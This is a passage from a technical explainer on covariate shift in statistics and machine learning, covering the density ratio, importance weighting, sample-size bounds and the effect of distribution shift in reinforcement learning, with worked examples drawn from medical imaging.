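# Covariate shift and distributional shift: the classical statistics and its relevance to reinforcement learning

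## What covariate shift is and the ideas needed to follow it

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a predictive model, which statisticians call covariates, follow a different distribution in use than they did in training, while the relation between an input and its correct output stays the same. It is one kind of distributional shift, the general name for any difference between the distribution of the training data (the source distribution) and the distribution of the data on which the model is used (the target distribution). Most textbook methods of machine learning assume that the two are identical. Statisticians have studied the case where they differ since the middle of the twentieth century, at first for surveys. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and so produces its own data.

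In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, for example, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart, on four public collections of chest X-rays that come mostly from adults. They then tested the networks on X-rays of healthy children aged ten or under from a hospital in Vietnam, so any cardiomegaly the networks reported was a false alarm. False alarms were more common in younger children, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and false-alarm rate, whichever collection the network had been trained on. Healthy adults showed no consistent pattern with age, and adjusting the contrast of the children's images did not fix the problem. The likely cause is that a small child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's does. Doctors allow for this, but the networks probably had not learned to, because their training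 data included almost no infants.

The harm from covariate shift depends on the task and on how far the new inputs lie from the old ones. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* summarises a 2023 study of lung outlining. Networks trained on adult images did clearly worse on the youngest children than a network trained on images of children, but matched or beat it on the two older age groups. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviews 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive-care patients, only 84 of which included a test at a new hospital. The review compares performance using the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not. At new hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more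 than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. These figures include drops from every cause, such as overfitting to the original patients, so they only partly reflect covariate shift.

### Training and the assumption behind it

Training a model means choosing, from some family of functions, the one with the smallest average loss on a sample. Write x for the input (an X-ray, a patient's record) and y for the correct output. A function f with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters, turns x into a prediction. A loss function scores that prediction against y: the squared error (f(x) − y)² when y is a quantity, or 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one when y is a category. With n training examples, training looks for the θ that minimises

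(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

The aim of training is a low expected loss on cases the model has not yet seen. For any fixed function, the average loss over a large sample is close to the expected loss under the distribution that produced the sample, called the source distribution. Using this average to estimate the loss on future cases requires assuming that they come from the source distribution too. In *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on covariate shift, Sugiyama and Kawanabe name robot control, brain-signal analysis and bioinformatics as fields where this assumption fails. They argue that some other assumption must then replace it, because training data carry no information about test data to which they have no connection.

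The usual safeguard, a test set held back from training, can expose overfitting but not the effect of covariate shift, because it also comes from the source distribution. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients. At a hospital where 80% of patients are under 65, its error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, and the error rate on a held-out test set from that hospital will be about 8%. At a hospital where only half are under 65, the same model misdiagnoses 12.5% of patients, even though its error rate within each age group is unchanged.

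### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Inputs and outputs together have a joint distribution p(x, y), and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the distribution of outputs among cases with input x. In the other split, p(y) is how often each output occurs, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with output y. Both splits are always valid, but the choice between them matters when the joint distribution changes, because each suggests a different factor that might stay the same.

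Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Let x be a person's recent smoking habits and y whether they develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given habit, if we ignore passive smoking and hidden common causes, as Storkey does in his example.

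Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Suppose a word occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing the word has a 95% probability of being spam. If spam falls to 5% of mail, that probability drops to 51%, even though the word is as common within each class as before. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x), and a filter that learned p(y|x) directly becomes inaccurate. If the new proportion of spam is known, the filter is easy to correct by keeping p(x|y), substituting the new p(y), and applying Bayes' rule again. According to Storkey, covariate shift is a natural assumption when the input causes the output, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is natural when the output causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

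Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) that does not follow from a change in p(y) alone. Two households with the same income and number of children may differ in whether they have public health insurance because their states have different rules. Predictions based on labelled examples from one state will then be wrong for the other, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct them.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. "Dataset shift" usually means distributional shift in general.

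Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what x includes. If x were only the ratio of heart width to chest width, the X-ray example would be concept shift, because the same ratio can be healthy in a toddler and a warning sign in an adult. If x is the whole image and the image shows the patient's age, p(y|x) can be the same for everyone, in which case the change from adults to children is covariate shift.

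Real moves tend to mix the kinds. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a change in average loss into two parts. Let L_S(x) be the average loss at input x when outputs follow the source relation, and L_T(x) the same when they follow the target relation. Writing E_S and E_T for averages over source and target inputs,

change in loss = (E_T[L_S(x)] − E_S[L_S(x)]) + E_T[L_T(x) − L_S(x)].

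The bracket is the effect of new inputs under the old relation, and the remaining term is the effect of the new relation on the new inputs. The researchers applied tests built on this split to a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their insurance. Both kinds of shift appeared to do harm in some subgroup of patients. The researchers traced the problem to one variable, the number of emergency-department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After they corrected it, the test no longer showed significant harm from covariate shift, so some of the apparent difference in patients came from how the data were extracted.

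A model can also allow for mixtures of covariate shift and label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* reports criticism that either shift alone is too narrow for common tasks. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) models the chance that a case enters the data as proportional to w_X(x) w_Y(y). A constant w_Y gives covariate shift, a constant w_X gives label shift, and if neither is constant, the result is a mixture.

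The assumption of covariate shift is also hard to check. Someone about to deploy a model typically has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They can use these to compare the two input distributions, but Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that they can't test whether p(y|x) has stayed the same. Belief in a stable p(y|x) therefore has to rest on knowledge of the subject.

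### Density ratio, support, misspecification and KL divergence

The density ratio, or importance weight, compares how common an input is in the two distributions:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

where p_T is the target density and p_S the source density. In the two-hospital example, w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for patients under 65 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. Multiply each group's errors at the first hospital by its weight and the result is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, the error rate at the second hospital, computed without a single diagnosis from there. This works for any function g, because p_S cancels: E_S[w(x) g(x)] = E_T[g(x)]. Importance weighting rests on this identity, and its price is that large weights make estimates noisy.

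The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. The identity holds only if the target's support lies inside the source's. If the target contains infants and the source contains none, w would require division by zero, and no weighting of adult X-rays can make up for the missing infant X-rays. Ulichney and Coston require the stronger condition that w(x) never exceeds some fixed constant. Equal supports do not guarantee this. For example, if the source and target are bell curves with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 respectively, then w(x) = exp(x − ½), which is about 0.6 at x = 0 and about 12 at x = 3, and grows without limit as x increases.

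A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and output, and misspecified otherwise. For example, a straight-line model is misspecified when the true relation is curved. Sugiyama and Kawanabe assume that every practical model is misspecified to some degree, and they leave out models that are not even roughly right. The distinction determines when weighting is worth doing, because a correctly specified model needs no weights if data is unlimited.

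The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far apart two distributions p and q are. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken under p:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p(x)/q(x))].

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if p gives positive probability to inputs that have zero probability under q. With p as the target and q as the source, the ratio inside the logarithm is w(x). The value depends on the order of the distributions. For the two hospitals, it is 0.22 with the target first and 0.19 with the source first, using natural logarithms.

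### Where the ideas came from

Weighting began with surveys. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, estimated population totals from samples in which some units were more likely to be selected than others. Their estimate divides each sampled unit's value by its probability of selection and adds up the results, so a household with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. If the population has density p(x) and a unit with input x is selected with probability π(x), the sample's density is proportional to p(x)π(x). The ratio of the population density to the sample density is then proportional to 1/π(x), so a survey weight is an importance weight up to a constant.

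Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, addressed a harder case, where selection depends on the outcome even among people with the same x. For example, an economist sees wages only for people who have jobs, and people who could earn little may stay out of work for that reason. Heckman treated the resulting bias as a kind of omitted variable. His two-stage method first models who enters the sample, then adds a correction term to an ordinary regression. Storkey observes that if the random part of selection is independent of the random part of the outcome, the bias vanishes and only covariate shift remains.

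Hidetoshi Shimodaira named covariate shift in a 2000 paper on weighting the likelihood, and the 2009 volume grew out of a 2006 workshop that brought the scattered work together. In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy used the term "internal covariate shift" to motivate batch normalisation, a technique for training deep networks. Their term refers to a different idea, the change in the inputs to a network's inner layers as the earlier layers change during training.

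### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, learns from numerical rewards instead of correct outputs. At each step it observes a state s, chooses an action a, and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, often with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) is a rule, often random, for choosing an action in each state, and the goal is to find a policy with a high expected return. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy.

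Each policy also has a state distribution, which is how often each state comes up while that policy acts. Learning is on-policy when the data come from the policy the learner is evaluating or improving, and off-policy when they come from a different one. For example, a clinic is working off-policy when it judges a new dosing rule from records of its doctors' past prescriptions. The doctors' prescribing habits are the behaviour policy, and the new rule is the target policy.

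In supervised learning, the shift usually has causes outside the model. For example, a hospital buys a model or a government bans smoking. The model's parameters don't affect which patients arrive in either case. Exceptions include active learning, where the learner picks which inputs to have labelled, and predictions that lead people to act in ways that alter later data. In reinforcement learning, the learner's own behaviour routinely changes the distribution of its inputs. For example, a delivery robot might turn left at a junction nine times in ten, so most of its experience beyond the junction is of the left corridor. If it learns that the right corridor is quicker and starts turning right eight times in ten, the right corridor's share of its data beyond the junction rises from 10% to 80%, a density ratio of 8, even though the building hasn't changed. If its behaviour improves further,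 the distribution will shift again.

How closely this resembles covariate shift depends on what the robot is trying to predict. The policy doesn't affect how the next state follows from the current state and action, so for a model of the building, a new policy changes only the distribution of inputs. For a value function, a new policy can also change the correct answer for the same state, because the return from a state depends on what the policy does afterwards.

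## Why a model can fail when only the inputs change

Covariate shift leaves the correct answer for every input unchanged, but it can still harm a model because the model only approximates the true relation between inputs and answers. Training makes the approximation good where source inputs are common, but it can be poor elsewhere for three reasons. The model may be misspecified, so that fitting one region better means fitting another worse. The source may contain too few examples in the region where the target lies, or it may contain none there.

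### A model that cannot represent the true relation

Suppose that y = x² exactly and that the source inputs are uniform on [0,1]. The straight line with the lowest expected squared error is x − 1/6, and its error is 1/180, or about 0.006. The same line has an error of 241/180, or about 1.34, on inputs uniform on [1,2]. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The line 3x − 13/6 has an error of only 1/180 on [1,2], but no single line fits both intervals that well, and training on the source data picks the one that fits [0,1]. A quadratic model recovers x² from any three distinct inputs and has no error on either interval.

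More source data would not make the line fit the target well, even if some of the data came from the target region. Suppose 90% of source inputs come from [0,1] and 10% from [1,2], while the target is still uniform on [1,2]. As the data grow, the least-squares line approaches 1.62x − 0.44, whose error on the target is 0.285, about 51 times that of the best line for the target. Weighting each example by its density ratio (0 on [0,1] and 10 on [1,2]) would make the fit approach that best line instead.

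Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, established the general pattern for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. (With normally distributed noise of constant variance, this is least squares.) Unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the parameters that minimise the KL divergence from the true p(y|x) to the model's, averaged over source inputs. The best parameters for the target minimise the same divergence averaged over target inputs. These parameters usually differ when the model is misspecified, and Shimodaira showed that the density ratio is then the best weight in the limit of large samples.

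In a correctly specified model they coincide. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give a short argument. Let θ* be the true parameters. At any input x, averaging over outputs drawn from the true relation,

E[log p(y|x; θ*) − log p(y|x; θ)] = KL(p(·|x; θ*) ‖ p(·|x; θ)) ≥ 0.

Since θ* is the best choice at each x separately, it is the best choice under every distribution of inputs. If the source inputs vary enough to determine θ*, weighted and unweighted estimates both converge to it and differ only in how noisy they are. Shimodaira found that in this case the unweighted estimate is asymptotically the best of the weighted-likelihood estimates.

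In the nine-to-one mixture, suppose the true relationship is a straight line plus noise of variance σ². With n source examples, the noise adds about 6.2σ²/n to the expected squared error on [1,2] without weights and 20σ²/n with them. Weighting increases this error because it discards nine in ten examples, which also carry information about the line.

When the truth is x² and the labels are noisy, the two effects oppose each other. With noise of variance 4, the unweighted line's error exceeds the best line's by about 0.28 + 25/n, and the weighted line's error exceeds it by about 80/n, so weighting reduces the error only above roughly 200 examples. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira proposed a compromise between no weighting and full weighting, chosen by a criterion that estimates the expected loss. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) instead fits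 several models, each weighting the examples by the estimated density ratio raised to a different exponent, and averages them. An exponent of 0 gives ordinary least squares and 1 gives full weighting. Under misspecification, this average does asymptotically as well as the best mixture of those fits.

### Too few examples where the target lies

With a correct model, the remaining error comes from noise in the source labels, and covariate shift can magnify it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out by how much. They measure an estimate by its excess risk, which is its expected loss on the target minus that of the true parameters, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. Once the number of source examples n passes a threshold, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is, with high probability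 and up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S is the Fisher information of the source, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the true parameters, averaged over source inputs. The data determine the parameters more precisely where the curvature is higher. The variance of the estimate is roughly I_S⁻¹/n. I_T is the same average taken over target inputs, and it measures how much a given error in the parameters raises the loss on the target. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If source and target are the same, I_T I_S⁻¹ is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of parameters.

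For linear regression on d inputs, let the source inputs be independent standard normal variables and let the target inputs have mean μ and variance τ². The trace is then ‖μ‖² + τ²d. If there are ten inputs and the mean shifts by 10 units while the variance stays the same, the trace rises from 10 to 110, so matching the old accuracy takes about eleven times as many source examples. The density ratio is unbounded in this example, but that does not affect the result because the theorem does not use the ratio.

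Shifting the inputs increases a model's error even when the shift is in a direction that has no effect on the output. In a logistic regression example, Ge and colleagues move the inputs a distance r at right angles to the true coefficient vector, and the trace grows like d + r². This happens because the estimated coefficients are never exactly zero in the irrelevant direction, and a large r multiplies that error.

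Ge and colleagues show that no other method can do much better than maximum likelihood in the worst case, even if it knows the target's input distribution exactly. For any estimator, some true parameter near any given starting point makes the expected excess risk at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), once n is large enough. Shimodaira had compared maximum likelihood only with other weighted-likelihood estimates, and only in the limit of infinite data.

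The trace also measures how much flexibility adds to the error. The table below gives the trace for polynomials fitted by least squares to noisy data on [0,1] and evaluated on [0,1] and then on [1,2]. The last column shows how many times more source data is needed to be as accurate on [1,2] as on [0,1].

| Model | Trace on [0,1] | Trace on [1,2] | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 255 | 85 |
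| Cubic | 4 | 5,884 | 1,471 |

If the true function is x², the quadratic and cubic models are both correctly specified. They perform almost equally well on the source distribution, but on [1,2] the cubic's error from noise is 23 times the quadratic's.

Ge and colleagues show that the ranking reverses in some misspecified problems, where unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters and the weighted version converges to the right ones. They also prove that the weighted version's excess risk falls in proportion to 1/n if the density ratio is bounded. Their proof that weighting is optimal covers only a specially constructed problem, whereas their result for correctly specified models covers every model that meets their regularity conditions.

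### Models with unlimited flexibility

These results concern models with a fixed number of parameters. Kernel ridge regression instead chooses a function f from an often infinite-dimensional family by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖f‖². The norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions, so a larger λ gives a smoother fit.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) assumes that the family contains the true function and that the density ratio is at most B. With a suitable λ, the unweighted method then has nearly the best worst-case error possible for any method. That error depends on B and n only through B/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a bound of 10 raises the worst-case error about as much as losing nine-tenths of the source data.

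The best λ shrinks as B grows, because smoothing distorts the fit, and a distortion that is small on average over the source can be up to B times larger on the target. For one common class of kernels, raising B from 1 to 8 halves the best λ. A penalty tuned on held-out source data can therefore be too strong for the target.

Ma and colleagues also found that some unweighted methods can fail even when the model is correct. One such method minimises the squared error while capping the norm at that of the true function, instead of penalising it. The two approaches are equally good without covariate shift, but under covariate shift the capped method's error is at least of order B³/n² on some problems. If B grows like n^(2/3), that error never falls below some constant, while the penalised method's error still shrinks towards zero. The cap rules out the fit with a well-chosen penalty, because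 that fit has a norm well above that of the true function.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that when the family does not contain the true function, kernel ridge regression behaves like the straight line fitted to x². It converges to the function in the family closest to the true one, with distance averaged over source inputs if the fit is unweighted and over target inputs if it uses density-ratio weights. The gap between these two limits appears in their error bound as a term that does not shrink with n.

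This agrees with the result of Ma and colleagues, since the gap is zero when the family contains the truth. Gogolashvili and colleagues say the gap also vanishes when the family is dense, meaning that it can approximate any reasonable function arbitrarily closely, as the family of a Gaussian kernel can. This second case adds less than it seems to, because their theorem assumes that a closest function exists within the family, which is possible in a dense family only if the family contains the truth.

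### Whether large models are approximately correct

Ge and colleagues argue that their correctly specified setting suits modern practice, because models with enormous numbers of parameters are expressive enough to make most problems "approximately" well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues also expect extra parameters to bring the misspecified case closer to the correctly specified one. Extra parameters do address the cause of the straight line's failure, since a network flexible enough to follow the data everywhere can fit one region without fitting another worse. But this does not show that the theorem for correctly specified models applies to such a network.

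A model with a small error on the source can have a large error on the target. Suppose that one function in the model class is wrong by ε at every input, and that another is exactly right on 99% of source inputs but wrong by 5ε on the other 1%. The second has a mean squared error of 0.25ε² on the source, against ε² for the first, so least squares selects the second. If the target consists entirely of that 1%, the second function's error there is 25ε², while the first's is still ε². *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this misspecification amplification. The harm from using a model class that is only approximately correct therefore depends on how large the density ratio gets.

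Besides a correct model, the theorem requires the Fisher information I_S to be positive definite, which means that the source data determine every parameter. Suppose a quadratic model is trained on source inputs only at 0 and 1. Every function x² + c·x(x − 1) fits those points exactly, but at x = 2 the prediction is 4 + 2c, which could be anything. I_S then has no inverse, and the bound does not apply. Networks with more parameters than training examples commonly have a similar problem, because many parameter settings fit the source equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. Ge and colleagues list removing this assumption as future work. Adding parameters makes it more plausible that the model is correct but less plausible that I_S is positive definite, so the theorem can't be used to conclude that a large network is safe under covariate shift.

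### No examples where the target lies

If the source has no examples at all in some region of the target, only assumptions about the true function can fill the gap. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions are enough. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and must classify the target inputs as 0 or 1. They considered three conditions:

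- covariate shift holds;
- the source and target input distributions are close, in the sense that they give similar probabilities to any region where two classifiers in the model class disagree;
- some single classifier in the class has a low error on both source and target.

The last two together are sufficient, even for a learner that ignores the target inputs. Covariate shift with only one of them is not enough, because for every learning algorithm and sample size there is a problem on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the target, which is no better than guessing.

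"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" gives an example that shows how little covariate shift guarantees by itself. The inputs lie on closely spaced marks along the interval [0,1]. Source inputs fall only on odd-numbered marks, where the label is always 0, and target inputs fall only on even-numbered marks, where it is always 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has two different labels. The two input distributions also look nearly identical to a classifier that splits the interval at a threshold. But a threshold trained on the source is wrong on almost all of the target.

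The impossibility proofs construct two labellings that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. The learner receives the same data under both labellings, so whatever it predicts, its two error rates on target inputs add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

Reweighting does not solve this problem. In another construction, the source labels are 1 except on a stretch near the right-hand end of the interval, where they are 0. The target lies in a shorter stretch beyond that, where the neighbouring source points have label 1. The classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Unweighted training misclassifies the source points in the shorter stretch and predicts 0 across the target, while giving more weight to the source points nearest the target changes the prediction there to 1. If the true target labels are 1, reweighting reduces the error from 100%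 to zero, and if they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. When source and target points interleave without coinciding, both labelings of the target are consistent with covariate shift and with all the data.

Requiring the source to give every target input some tiny probability would help little, because a realistic sample would still miss most of them. Ben-David and Urner assumed far more in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), including a small class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the target. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect.

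Stronger assumptions about the function can make up for the missing data. Knowing its formula up to a few unknowns helps most. The quadratic model in the table can predict on [1,2] from examples on [0,1] alone, but it needs 85 times as much data. Assuming smoothness helps less. If y changes by at most 4 per unit of x and equals 1 at x = 1, then at x = 2 it lies between −3 and 5. This rules out labels that flip between neighbouring marks and is informative close to the source, but the range of possible values widens with distance.

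When the effects of inputs add up, a model can predict the outcome for combinations that are missing from the source data. Suppose the source data cover young patients at low and high doses, but old patients only at low doses. If the effects of age and dose add up, old patients' response to a high dose is their response to a low dose plus the difference the higher dose makes in young patients. If the two effects interact, this calculation gives a wrong answer, and no check on the source data would detect the error.

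Labelled target examples can reveal it, and sometimes very few are enough. In the construction with two opposite labellings, the learner could identify the true labelling from a single target label.

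## Correcting the shift by weighting training examples

If the source contains examples throughout the target's region, importance weighting can steer training towards the model that is best for the target. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where w(x) is the density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x). When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is the pseudo-maximum likelihood method of sample surveys, as Shimodaira points out in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Most of what follows takes w as known, although in practice it usually has to come from an estimate with errors of its own.

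### The weighting identity

For any fixed function f, the weighted average loss under the source equals the plain average loss under the target:

E_S[w(x) loss(f(x), y)]
= ∫∫ w(x) loss(f(x), y) p_S(y|x) p_S(x) dy dx
= ∫∫ loss(f(x), y) p_S(y|x) p_T(x) dy dx
= ∫∫ loss(f(x), y) p_T(y|x) p_T(x) dy dx
= E_T[loss(f(x), y)].

The second integral replaces w(x)p_S(x) in the first with p_T(x), which is valid only if p_S(x) is positive wherever p_T(x) is. If 20% of target inputs lie outside the source's support, the weighted average omits their loss, however large.

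The step from the second integral to the third replaces p_S(y|x) with p_T(y|x), which covariate shift assumes are equal. If they differ, the weighted average still estimates the second integral, which is the loss on target inputs with outputs drawn from p_S(y|x).

Suppose y = x² without noise, with source inputs uniform on [0,2] and target inputs uniform on [1,2]. The source density is 1/2 and the target density is 1, so w is 0 below x = 1 and 2 above it. The best unweighted fit is the line 2x − 2/3, which has an expected squared error of 4/45 on the target. The weighted fit is 3x − 13/6, the best line for this target in the earlier example, and it reduces the error by a factor of 16, to 1/180.

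The weighted line has an error of 1.34 on [0,1], compared with 0.089 for the unweighted line, but no target inputs fall in that interval. Weighting also discards about half of the training examples, which makes the fit less precise if the outputs are noisy.

### What the weights cost

The weights always average 1 under the source, because E_S[w(x)] is the integral of p_T. Weighting therefore moves influence from some examples to others, and the estimate gets noisier as the weights become more uneven. If ℓ is the loss on one example and R is the expected loss on the target, the variance of the weighted average over n examples is

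(E_S[w(x)² ℓ²] − R²) / n.

For losses between 0 and 1, this is at most E_S[w(x)²]/n, the second moment of the weights divided by n. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for a ratio learned by a neural network, using the learned ratio's second moment instead of the true ratio's.

Since the mean weight is 1, the second moment E_S[w(x)²] is 1 plus the variance of the weights. That variance, E_S[(w(x) − 1)²], is the chi-squared divergence χ², a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. So E_S[w(x)²] = 1 + χ².

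Dividing n by the second moment gives the usual approximation to the effective sample size, the number of unweighted target examples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size ≈ n / E_S[w(x)²].

In the example with the line, the second moment is ½ × 2² = 2, so 200 source examples are worth about 100 target examples. On average, 100 of the 200 source examples also fall in [1,2].

The cost grows quickly with the distance between the distributions. Let the source and target be bell curves with variance 1 and means 0 and m. Then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and

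E_S[w(x)²] = exp(−m²) E_S[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) exp(2m²) = exp(m²).

By this formula, 10,000 source examples are worth about 3,679 target examples when m = 1, about 183 when m = 2, and about 1 when m = 3.

When several independent inputs shift, the second moments of their weights multiply. If each of 20 inputs shifts by half a standard deviation, the combined second moment is exp(20 × 0.25), or about 148, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 67. If only one of the 20 shifts, the second moment is about 1.28. In *Importance Sampling*, Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) similarly qualify the common claim that importance weighting fails in high dimensions. In the Gaussian problems they study, the number of variables matters less than an "intrinsic" dimension, which reflects how much the data change the distribution.

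These figures come from the exact second moment. With real data, the standard estimate of the effective sample size is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², computed from the weights in the sample, and it can be far too high. When m = 3, nearly all of the second moment comes from inputs near x = 6, but a source input exceeds 5 only about three times in ten million. A sample of 10,000 will almost never contain such an input, so the estimate will typically be a few dozen instead of 1. For a similar reason, *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) warns against using the variance observed in a sample to judge whether an importance sampling estimate has converged.

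The formula also gives the same value whatever function is being averaged. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) pointed this out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, where they traced the formula's derivation and found that it also leaves out bias and drops a remainder term that may be large. They tested the formula on two bell curves of variance 1, using weights to estimate the target's mean. It gave too high a value in every case, and the gap widened as the curves moved apart. Even with the exact second moment, the formula's value for a large sample in this problem is too high by a factor of 1 + m², so at m = 1 the 10,000 examples are worth about 1,840. The formula can also give too low a value. Elvira and colleagues found that when the source was moderately wider than the target, weighted source examples could estimate the mean better than the same number of target examples.

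Papers disagree somewhat about how many examples weighting needs. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes a sample larger than the second moment as both necessary and sufficient for accuracy. *The sample size required in importance sampling* gives a requirement of roughly exp(KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the target from the source. For the two bell curves, this divergence is m²/2, so at m = 3 the two rules give about 8,100 and 90. The KL rule also allows a margin for fluctuations in log w, which have a standard deviation of 3 here and could change the answer by a factor of 20 or more. The two rules clearly differ when m is much larger.

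The second-moment and KL rules differ partly because they define accuracy differently. The second moment governs the mean squared error, which a few rare examples with very large weights can dominate. The KL rule requires only that the estimate be close with high probability. An effective sample size of 1 at m = 3 therefore makes a typical sample look worse than it is.

### Guarantees for learning with weights

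Training compares many functions, so the weighted average must be accurate for all of them together. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved bounds for this case, assuming that w is known and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Let R(h) be the target loss of a function h and R̂(h) its weighted average loss on n source examples. If no weight exceeds M and the model class contains H functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

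R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2M·L/(3n) + √(2·E_S[w²]·L/n), where L = log H + log(1/δ).

The largest weight M appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, while the second moment appears in a term that shrinks more slowly. If M = 100, the second moment is 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a single function allows an error of about 0.055. A simpler bound based on M alone allows 1.36, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

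Cortes and colleagues also proved that the dependence on the second moment is unavoidable. If the class contains a function that is wrong everywhere, and n is large enough compared with M, then with at least some fixed probability the weighted average loss of some function in the class differs from its true loss by at least √((E_S[w²] − 1)/(4n)). The always-wrong function has a true loss of 1, but its weighted loss is the average weight in the sample, which fluctuates around 1.

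Bounded weights are rare in practice. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of variance 1 whose means differ by 0.05. The ratio of their densities has no upper limit, but its second moment is about 1.0025, so weighting adds almost no variance. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that needs only a finite second moment. Its error term shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. The 2012 notes trace the exponent 3/8 to a simplification late in the proof, and Cortes and colleagues say that a more complicated version of the bound converges faster.

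The second moment of the weights can be infinite even when the source and target have the same support. For normal distributions with standard deviations σ_S and σ_T, it is finite only if σ_S > σ_T/√2. A source much narrower than the target produces too few examples in the target's tails, and those few get enormous weights. If both means are 0, σ_S = 1 and σ_T = 10, the most extreme of 10,000 source inputs lies about 4 from the centre. About two-thirds of the target distribution lies farther out, and a handful of extreme examples can determine which function training selects.

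Cortes and colleagues showed this with a two-dimensional classification problem. Points inside the unit circle were positive and all others negative, and the classifiers were straight lines tangent to the circle. The target was an equal mixture of bell curves centred at (0,0) and (0,2), and the source was a mixture of bell curves centred at (0,0) and (2,0). With σ_S = 0.75σ_T, just above the threshold, weighted training converged fairly quickly. With σ_S = 0.3σ_T, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points and varied widely across the 40 runs.

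### Weaker weights and the bias they add

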